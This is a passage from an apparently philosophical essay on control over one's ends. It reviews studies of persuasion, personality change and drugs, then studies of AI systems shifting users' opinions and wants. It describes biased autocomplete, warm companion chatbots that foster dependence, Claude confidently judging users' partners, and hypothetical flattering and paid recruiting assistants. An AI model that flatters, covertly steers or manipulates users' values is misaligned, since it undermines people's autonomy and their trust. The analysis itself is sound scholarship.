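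An experiment in Argentina about three years later had a different result. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's replies to political statements, both face to face and online, and found no change in how they intended to vote. People were also less confident about the altered replies than the genuine ones, even when they had not reported anything wrong. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback did make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, though the paper claims only that this lasted "at least momentarily". Changes in voting are also weak evidence of changes in final ends, because a voter may switch parties after changing her mind about which one will do more for schools, while still wanting good schools as much as before.

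The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues. They altered the answers 140 people had given about political issues, and the participants corrected about half of the changes. When the participants rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who also had to argue for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

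Misremembering may be part of the explanation. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants answered questions about a film they had watched, and the researchers altered some of the answers. When participants failed to notice an alteration, they later remembered the film in line with it 68 per cent of the time. They changed only 19 per cent of their unaltered answers. A person who wrongly believes she has always supported a tax may then support it just to be consistent.

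But memory does not explain why giving arguments made the shift larger. Strandberg's participants seem to have changed their views partly by thinking about them, which is how evaluative control works, but they were reasoning from a false belief that the experimenters had given them. This fits Hieronymi's remark that people can manage the beliefs of others quite effectively. The participants lost some control over their opinions because the experimenters arranged what they had to think about. They kept some control, since they caught about half of the alterations and could have rejected the rest if someone had shown them their original answers.

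### Becoming more outgoing on purpose

The people in these experiments had not asked anyone to change their minds. Other researchers have studied people who want to change themselves, usually in the "Big Five" personality traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and negative emotionality (a tendency to feel anxious or low). Someone who wants to become more conscientious wants to be moved by different things, so the wish resembles what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire.

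The psychologist Nathan Hudson has examined whether wanting to change one's personality is enough to change it. In *You Have to Follow Through* (2019), Hudson and colleagues tracked 377 students for fifteen weeks. Each week the students could accept "challenges" designed to bring their behaviour closer to the traits they wanted. For example, a student hoping to be more outgoing might agree to say hello to a cashier. The more challenges students completed, the more their traits changed in the direction they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them did not predict this change.

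The students decided how many challenges to complete, so the study can't rule out that those who completed more were already changing for some other reason. Not all researchers think that wishing achieves nothing. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* says that merely having a goal to change can start the process, though it agrees that regular small activities can bring change about. The two claims are compatible if people who have the goal often start acting on it without being given exercises.

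A randomised trial can separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of being someone who finishes them. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018), in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, described plans for a large trial in which some people would start at once and others would join a waiting list. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* reports that 1,523 adults took part. They chose a trait to increase or decrease, and for three months a chatbot contacted them twice a day with tasks, information and encouragement. The most popular goals were to reduce negative emotionality (27 per cent), become more conscientious (26 per cent) and become more extraverted (25 per cent).

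In results published by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues in 2021, people who had received the coaching reported more change in their chosen trait than those who were still waiting. The average difference was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and the change lasted for at least three months after the coaching ended. However, those on the waiting list waited only a month, so the trial had no comparison group for most of the coaching or for the follow-up. People who have spent three months working on themselves may also want to believe that it worked. As a check on this, the trial also asked friends, relatives and partners, who noticed a change in people trying to increase a trait but no clear change in those trying to decrease one. This may be because it is easier to see that someone has started going to parties than that they have stopped lying awake worrying.

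*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a smaller trial that asked people more directly about their ends. The participants were healthy older adults and people with multiple sclerosis. They identified their values, then set goals, tracked their progress on a phone and talked to a coach. After twelve weeks, conscientiousness had risen in the coached group and had not changed in the waitlist group. Only 44 of the original 60 people were still taking part, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers measured conscientiousness but not whether people's values had changed.

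These trials show people gaining managerial control by using tasks and reminders, as the smoker uses patches. Schopenhauer thought that character never changes, and the results count against him if the trials measured character in his sense. He could answer that the participants only learned new habits and kept their deepest dispositions. But if a man who used to dread company now looks forward to it, and his wife agrees, it is hard to say what further change Schopenhauer would accept as a change of character.

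The trials do not weaken Strawson's argument, because no trial could show that a shy man who became sociable was the original source of his wish to be sociable. The volunteers were also unusual in already wanting to change, so the trials provide little evidence about people who are content with traits that they might, on reflection, be better off without.

### A new taste in music

Sometimes a want changes without anybody intending it. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient called Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Medication and therapy had not helped enough, so in 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six weeks he could put off his compulsions, and after six months, with further therapy,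 his disorder had gone from extremely severe to mild.

Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Beatles and some Dutch-language songs, and the Rolling Stones most of all. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing that he had stopped listening to Cash.

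This is a single case, and nobody switched the stimulator on and off in secret to test the connection. Still, his old taste returned each time the battery died, which is strong evidence that the stimulation was keeping the new one going, though it does not show exactly how. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the current may have affected how his brain processed rhythm and tone. They also suggest that he had become more confident and that the songs suited his new image of himself (he had started calling himself "Mr. B. II").

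By Frankfurt's standard, the new taste looks like Mr. B.'s own. He was delighted with the music, felt neither obsessed nor compelled, and was not uncomfortable when something stopped him from listening. He could say what he liked about it, such as the rawness of the voice and its fullness in Cash's later years. Someone who had come to like Cash in the ordinary way might have given the same reasons. But Mr. B.'s liking for the voice depended on the battery, and good reasons for preferring Cash would not have sustained it once the battery ran out.

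Mr. B.'s case resembles that of Beth, whose dean hired brainwashers to make her love philosophy, in that something changed what each of them wanted without going through their judgement. But Mr. B. had agreed to the operation, and nobody was trying to alter his taste in music. He also gained a great deal of control over his life when his compulsions weakened. He had no control over acquiring the new taste, but it did him little harm, and few people would mind exchanging the Rolling Stones for Johnny Cash if it meant they could leave the house without panicking. They would probably object if the stimulation had made him indifferent to his wife.

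### Craving less

A craving is closer to the smoker's problem than a taste for one singer is, and it is easier to test. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that affects appetite. Patients taking it for other reasons had reported losing interest in alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the drug has this effect in 48 people who had a drinking problem but were neither seeking treatment nor trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half received weekly low-dose injections of semaglutide and half received a placebo.

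Participants on semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank. But they drank on just as many days as before, and their average consumption over all days was not clearly lower than in the placebo group. In a laboratory session, participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to fifty minutes, and could then drink freely for two hours. Semaglutide did not change how long they waited, but among the 25 people who provided full data on drinking in the laboratory, those on the drug drank less.

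With so few people, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that semaglutide weakens the want without making people any better at resisting it. Hendershot and colleagues note that participants drank less without trying to. So although they had agreed to take the drug, they were not using it to manage a want they were unhappy with. A weaker craving makes things easier for a drinker who would rather drink less, but it takes away something that a drinker like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy with his craving, wants to keep.

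Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people in Copenhagen who did want to change and had sought treatment. They had both obesity and a drinking problem. All could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy on motivation, craving and the thoughts people use to give themselves permission to drink. For 26 weeks, half also took semaglutide, at a higher dose than in the earlier trial, and the others took a placebo.

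At the start, participants were drinking heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points in the semaglutide group and 26 in the placebo group, and craving also fell further with the drug. The fall in the placebo group might suggest that therapy and a decision to change can produce much of the reduction. However, a blood marker of recent drinking fell only in the semaglutide group, so people on the placebo may have been drinking more than they said. Over half of the semaglutide group had nausea, and many of them may have guessed from it that they were getting the drug. People who know they are on the drug may expect to want alcohol less.

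A trial of semaglutide tablets had more mixed results. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports that fifty people seeking treatment took either the tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. In the trial's main test, they held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and rated how much they wanted it. AJMC (2026) reports that the drug failed this test because both groups craved the drink about equally. Yet those on semaglutide reported fewer cravings in everyday life and drank less on the days when they drank. One rating in a laboratory may be a poor measure of craving, or the drug may affect how often people think of drinking more than how they feel when holding a drink.

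For people who want to drink less, taking semaglutide is a plain case of managerial control. Five of the fourteen people who dropped out of the placebo group in Copenhagen left because of a prescription for semaglutide, so some patients evidently wanted this control enough to get it elsewhere. The drug does not give them a reason to drink less, and they must already have one for the change to count as their own doing. By contrast, someone who takes it to lose weight may, after a few months, stop looking forward to a glass of wine with her sister on Fridays. If she notices, she can decide whether she minds and, if so, ask her doctor about stopping. Neither injection trial measured drinking after treatment ended, so they do not show whether she would get the old pleasure back.

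## What studies show about AI systems changing what people want

Semaglutide acts on a drinker's craving without giving them a new reason to drink less. But AI systems mostly influence people through what they write and show, so they will often change what people want by changing their beliefs or opinions. Most studies measure only the beliefs or opinions and don't measure whether people's wants change.

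### Four kinds of change

The law student described earlier hoped to be a judge but, after six months of talking to an AI assistant, wanted to teach. The assistant might have changed a *belief*, for example by telling the student how few lawyers become judges. It might have changed an *attitude*, which in survey research means being for or against something, such as long prison sentences. It might have changed a *want*, so that the student now hopes for a place on a teacher-training course. Or it might have changed a *final end*, so that the student now cares less about justice for its own sake or has come to love teaching for itself.

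One of these can change without the others. Suppose the student has always wanted above all to be useful to people, and the assistant convinces them that teachers are more useful than judges. The student now has a new belief and a new career plan but the same final end. Hume would expect most changes to be of this kind. Someone could also come to oppose long prison sentences and still want to be a judge, in order to give shorter ones. So a study that finds a change in people's opinions doesn't show whether their ends have changed.

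### Beliefs and opinions

Chatbots can change people's beliefs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list several experiments showing this in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In one experiment with 2,190 people, a short conversation with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. In another, people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points after talking to a chatbot and by 9 after talking to another person.

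Conversations with chatbots also change people's opinions about policy, by about 12 points in a study of nearly 77,000 people. When about 26,000 people read a fixed text on a policy issue instead, AI-written text moved their opinions 9 points and human-written text moved them 8. Some studies found that tailoring the message to the reader added about 3 points, and others found little or no gain.

Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI-generated manipulation is widespread outside experiments, or that it works better there than manipulation by people. AI lowers the cost of writing persuasive text, but distributing the text often costs more than writing it. In ordinary life, people also hear from competing sources and have more to lose by changing their minds about something they will act on.

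A tool can also influence people who use it for another purpose. In experiments that the information scientist Mor Naaman and his team published in March 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that some wrote alone while others had an AI system that offered to finish their sentences. The researchers had set the system to favour one side, so someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggestion that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

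Afterwards, participants rated their position on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who had not. The shift occurred even among people who had not accepted any suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The team also tried a disclaimer like ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes, but people remained highly susceptible. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI system for help.

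An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant that argued for one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. According to Bengio and colleagues, the shift was about 13 points, and fewer than 30 per cent of participants noticed the bias.

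*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, partly explains how a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The paper compares this to how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. Its evidence is not strictly causal, but the explanation fits the later experiments. For example, a writer may reject the wording of a suggestion about cruel punishment and still spend the next five minutes thinking about cruelty rather than the victims of crime. She is exercising evaluative control, but over reasons that somebody else selected.

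These writing experiments all measured attitudes. Half a point out of five is a modest change, and because people gave their ratings just after finishing an essay, the results cannot show whether the change will last. It might, since people in the choice-blindness experiments still leaned towards their altered political answers a week after arguing for them. Even a lasting change would probably not affect a final end. The argument about cruel and unusual punishment, for example, works only on someone who already cares about cruelty or the constitution.

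### What feeds promote and what people ask for

Social media companies influence people more by choosing which posts they see than by argument. Their feeds typically rank posts by predicted *engagement*, such as how likely the user is to reply, share or linger. Engagement is an uncertain sign of what someone wants. A person may reply to a post because they want to see more like it, or because it made them furious.

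Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

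Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were much angrier, and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed.

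The time people spend on Twitter doesn't by itself show that they want what the algorithm gives them. They may be somewhat like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who keeps taking the drug even though he doesn't want his craving to win. But most Twitter users are not addicts, and some may enjoy an argument more than they admit in a survey.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person's feed would have looked like with the ten tweets they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real feed built this way might look different.

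In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to detect which of nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition or security, each post expressed, and compared these with the values users said they held. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15).

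The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fit their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that did not. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a Democrat who keeps arguing with posts about tradition may get more of them. The evidence for this mechanism is limited because only 149 participants provided usable records of likes, reposts and replies, and the researchers say it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

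Values such as caring are close to what philosophers mean by final ends, so this study is more relevant than most. But it recorded people's values only once. Both studies can show that a feed does not match what people say they want or value, but neither can show that it changed what they want or value.

To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have to alter the feeds and measure the effects over time. Milli and colleagues describe one such experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023. It found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Another study by Guess's team found that reshared posts spread political news without detectably affecting beliefs or opinions.

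These null results deserve as much weight as the finding that tweets made people feel worse about their opponents. Someone can think less of the other side after reading an angry tweet and soon forget it. But the experiments could miss some effects, because changing some users' feeds does not change what everyone else posts. If writers have learned that angry posts get more readers, a person with a gentler feed will still read some of those posts. A feed can also influence whom people follow. Both effects could build up over years, but the possibility that a three-month experiment missed them is not evidence that they do.

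### Wanting a chatbot's company

The study that measured wants most directly is a trial with AI companions by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It tracked both *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two are often confused and usually go together, but some people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as can happen with gambling.

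The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same model, from very cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in getting to know the user. The researchers made these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity directly rather than by giving it written instructions, which a user might have overridden. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to either personal conversations or discussions of government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

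At first, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

The results for wanting were different. People who talked to warm chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. At the end of the month, they also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no such effect a month later. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, since people seemed to find the warmest one off-putting. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than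 the version with the strongest effects.

For most participants, liking and wanting still moved together, with both rising in 45 per cent and falling in 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. But 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

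Using a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on people's mental health or social lives. People felt slightly better right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who had personal conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

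Random assignment makes this good evidence that warmth caused the differences between the groups, but it is weaker evidence about how attachment grows. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and people are naturally sadder about an ending when it is close. Participants were also about twice as likely to take the time to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single conversation, but Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-conversation trial. And people who said they intended to seek out AI companions may not do so once the study is over.

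Still, the trial shows a change in what people want, not only in their opinions. It is less clear whether they gained a new *end*. A lonely man who plans to keep talking to a chatbot may want its company for its own sake, or he may have always wanted company and found an easy way to get it. He may also be glad of the new want or embarrassed by it. A score for future intentions would be the same in each case, though Frankfurt would think it matters a great deal whether the man endorses the want.

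Other research on companions is just as mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which heavy users were lonelier and saw less of other people, studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. Where heavy users are lonelier, the loneliness may have come before the heavy use. OpenAI reports signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. With the 700 million weekly users that the report counts, that is about a million people.

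### Asking a chatbot who is right

An experiment shows what happens when researchers tell people what to discuss, but companies that run chatbots can also look at what people choose to discuss. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

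They looked for three risks. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing to a partner. By values they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, which again is close to the idea of a final end. For value judgements, the scale had four levels:

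| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | Claude offers several perspectives and helps users work out their own values |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude and may say they trust nobody else's |

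Severe cases were rare, occurring in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

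Typically, users described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude often answered confidently, calling the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and users rarely pushed back.

Someone can ask Claude for a verdict and still keep their own values, just as they can when they ask a sister. Suppose a woman describes how her boyfriend checks her phone, Claude calls this controlling, and she leaves him. She now believes something new about him and perhaps judges him more harshly. But she may have wanted a partner who trusted her all along, in which case Claude's answer helped her act on an end she already had. If she had instead thought jealousy was a normal part of love and dropped that view because Claude said so, it would be more plausible that Claude's values had replaced hers. The classification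 would treat both cases alike if she asked the same questions in the same way.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured the *potential* for harm, but they also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in ways that did not fit their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation among the 1.5 million in which a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted.

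That null result is hard to interpret. The method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed may not notice, or may notice a year later. But the result is not evidence that such changes are common either. The classification is also approximate. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can mean confusing an occasional request for an opinion with regular dependence.

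The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs that a user had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values, the share was well below average, probably because those signs often included regret. So people seem to like having a chatbot decide for them, at least until a decision turns out badly. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less decisive answer.

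The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Records like these can show how often something happens, but they can't show which explanation is right.

### Changes that take months

AI systems might also affect people's ends indirectly, by weakening the skills people use to think about those ends. Bengio and colleagues count such skills as part of autonomy, along with having one's own values and being free to act on them. They describe a study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at spotting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In another study, of 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. The second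 study cannot show whether the tools weakened those habits or people with weaker habits used the tools more.

Neither study tested whether people got worse at deciding what to aim for. The skill of looking for tumours fades without practice, and the skill of weighing a career in law against one in teaching may fade too. But a student who hands routine essays to an AI system might have more time to think about what to do with her life.

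Bengio and colleagues report that few studies have followed people over long periods of chatbot use, though the first are appearing. The law student talked to the assistant for six months. Kirk's trial lasted four weeks, the conspiracy experiment checked on people after two months, and the Facebook and Instagram experiment ran for about three months. None of these three studies asked people what they wanted to do with their lives.

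To study the student's case, researchers would need to record what students wanted, and why, before they started talking to an assistant. To separate final ends from means, they could ask whether the students would still want to be judges if they could do just as much good in another job. They would also need to randomly assign some students to an assistant and others to a human adviser or to nobody, since students who choose to discuss their future with an AI system every week may already be having doubts. Plenty of law students change their plans without AI, so without a comparison group researchers couldn't tell how many of those who left for teaching would have left anyway.

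## Whether AI influence on ends takes control away, and how to tell counsel from manipulation

A trial with a comparison group could show that an AI assistant had led law students to want to teach, but not whether the assistant had taken away their control over their ends. That depends on whether they had such control in the first place, and on how the assistant changed their ends. *Counsel* is influence that respects a person's control over their ends. *Manipulation* bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about exactly what it is.

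### The argument that nothing is lost

A sceptic about control over ends might think that there is nothing to worry about, and argue as follows:

1. People never controlled their ends.
2. Nobody can lose what they never had.
3. So an AI system that shapes people's ends takes no control from them.

The second step is hard to dispute, but the argument seems reassuring only because "control" means one thing in the first step and another in the conclusion. Strawson's regress supports the first step only if control means ultimate control, which is being the original source of one's ends. If the word keeps that meaning throughout, the conclusion is true, but it means only that AI systems cannot take away something nobody has. If the word means managerial or evaluative control, the first step is false, because people in the coaching trials made themselves more outgoing or more conscientious, and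 people can revise their idea of a good parent by thinking about what they valued in their own parents.

People can also lose things they did not create. Nobody chose to have working eyes, but people can still go blind.

These kinds of control are easy to confuse. *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* (Yuan, 2026) quotes Hieronymi's description of students who leave a class on Newton's laws feeling that their choices no longer belong to them. Having learned that their choices have causes, the students conclude that they do not really make choices.

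In *Just Deserts*, Daniel Dennett and Gregg Caruso take opposite sides on free will but largely agree that people have some control over themselves. Dennett argues that one thing controls another only if it can monitor the results and adjust what it does. The past cannot do that, so although it made people who they are, it does not control them. He adds that as most people grow up, they gain control over their thoughts and attitudes as well as their actions. Caruso is a sceptic about free will, but he accepts that people have different degrees of control and autonomy. He denies only that this control makes them deserve blame or punishment just for having knowingly done wrong. So even a sceptic about free will can think that people have some control and could lose it.

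Dennett's definition makes AI influence look more serious, because an assistant can record that a student is still keen on the law and adjust its next message, whereas the student's childhood can't respond to her in this way. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Just Deserts*, Dennett accepts that people would have no free will if others could routinely control their choices, but thinks that controlling people is very difficult. The experiments with chatbots suggest that he is still right, since the chatbots shifted people's opinions without coming close to controlling anybody. But that could change if AI systems become better at influencing people.

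### What a thorough sceptic can still object to

Someone could go further than Caruso and deny that people have any control over their ends, even the managerial and evaluative kinds. Then AI systems would take no control away, but their influence might still be wrong. A man who trains a dog to fight harms the dog, even though the dog never controlled what it wanted. A student who leaves the law for a job they turn out to hate, and still has to pay off the law degree, is worse off whether or not they ever controlled their ends.

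This objection does not apply if the student is happy as a teacher. The sceptic could then object to domination, which is the power to direct someone else's life for one's own purposes. Oshana's contented slave is dominated even if his master never gives an unwelcome order, and regardless of where the slave's wants came from. A company that could turn thousands of law students into teachers whenever it liked would have a similar power over them. A chance meeting can change what a person wants just as much, but it serves nobody's purposes.

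Parents and schools also shape children's ends on purpose. People mostly accept this because their influence shrinks as children grow up and because other adults can see roughly what parents and schools are doing. A company's influence over its users need not shrink, and outsiders may know very little about it.

### Three assistants

The law student who gave up the idea of becoming a judge could have been talking to any of three assistants.

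The *honest assistant* gave true and relevant reasons. The student had mentioned tutoring first-year students, and the assistant asked what the student enjoyed about it. It also told the student how few lawyers become judges, how long that takes, and how little new teachers earn.

The *flattering assistant* praised teaching because the praise kept the student talking. Its developers had trained it to hold people's attention, and the student wrote longer messages whenever it said they would be a gifted teacher. Nobody at the company cared which career the student chose. Each compliment might have looked harmless on its own. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that when chatbots talk to people as if they care about them, the harm usually comes from the pattern of the relationship, not from any single reply.

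A company built the *recruiting assistant* to steer students into teaching, perhaps because schools paid for each recruit. The assistant tried one approach after another until the student lost interest in the law.

Some philosophical views lead to the same verdict on all three. Strawson would say the student was not the original source of either the new end or the old one. Pereboom would say the student does not deserve blame for disappointing their parents, whichever assistant they used, though he could still press the company to change its methods. Schopenhauer would say each assistant only supplied new motives, which worked because of the character the student already had.

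For Frankfurt, whether the new end is the student's own depends on how they relate to it now. If they are wholehearted about teaching, the end is theirs, even if the recruiting assistant produced it. Watson would ask whether teaching fits what the student values in a cool and honest moment, and in all three cases it could. As with Beth and the dean, both philosophers can still say that the company behaved badly, but that may not satisfy a student who feels cheated.

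Hume would look at the student's beliefs. The honest assistant corrected some of them. The flattering assistant may have convinced the student that they had a rare gift, and the wish to teach might disappear if they learned they had no such gift. But if the praise only made the thought of teaching pleasant, Hume could not call the new desire a mistake.

Christman's test separates the cases more clearly, because it depends on whether the student would have resisted the influence if they had attended to it. They would have had no reason to resist the honest assistant. They would probably have resisted the recruiting assistant, as most people would on learning that someone was paid for their change of heart. Students would differ about the flattering assistant. Some would be embarrassed and reconsider, while others would not mind how they came to consider a job they now love. Mele's conditions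 would rarely apply, because they cover only values that a person can no longer shed, and most students could still change their minds.

Westlund would ask whether the student can answer a friend who challenges the decision. A student who can only repeat the recruiting assistant's compliments would fail, but one who got good arguments from it could pass easily. Oshana would ask how much power the company has over the student's life. The company has little if the student can close the app and return to their law books, unless its influence is strong enough to stop them from wanting to.

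Richardson, Schmidtz and others who think that people can reason about their ends would consider what the student had to reason with. The honest assistant's questions might have helped the student realise that they were attracted to being a judge because they wanted to explain difficult things fairly, and that teaching offers more of this. The flattering assistant's compliments did not help the student work that out. The recruiting assistant may have given many true reasons, but it kept the attractions of the law out of the conversation, and a student can test a new end only against considerations that come to mind. Turyn could add that both the flattering and the recruiting assistants partly masked the student's ability to decide for reasons, as the neuroscientists masked Plum's.

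Any complaint the student has is about what the assistant did. So views based on how the student came to have the end are more useful here than views based only on the student's present state or the origin of everything.

### What makes influence manipulative

The brainwashers who changed Beth's values altered much of her mind at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this *global* manipulation. Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail. Few philosophers have examined how the two are related. The flattering and recruiting assistants are closer to the ordinary kind.

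One popular definition of manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They call an influence hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives the example of Facebook allowing advertisers to target teenagers when they feel "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager who sees such an advert cannot easily know why it appeared at that moment.

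In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can also be open. His example, which concerns a change of ends, is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them and does her best to ignore them, but she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

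A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that the adverts only reminded Zaire of a question she would have faced anyway. That reply is harder to make about another of Klenk's examples, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She may see what he is doing, but she still feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

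Klenk also objects that if manipulation must by definition stay hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's tricks has not faced manipulation. This objection is weaker, because the salesman has still tried to manipulate the buyer, just as someone who tells an unconvincing lie has still tried to deceive. But Klenk is right about the practical danger that governments that accept this definition might find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to stop companies from using them.

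Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If bypassing reason means leaving it out altogether, the definition fits subliminal messages, at least as people imagine them, but not nagging. A teenager who pesters his parents for a new phone doesn't stop them from reasoning about it. They may even buy it for the sensible reason that they want some peace.

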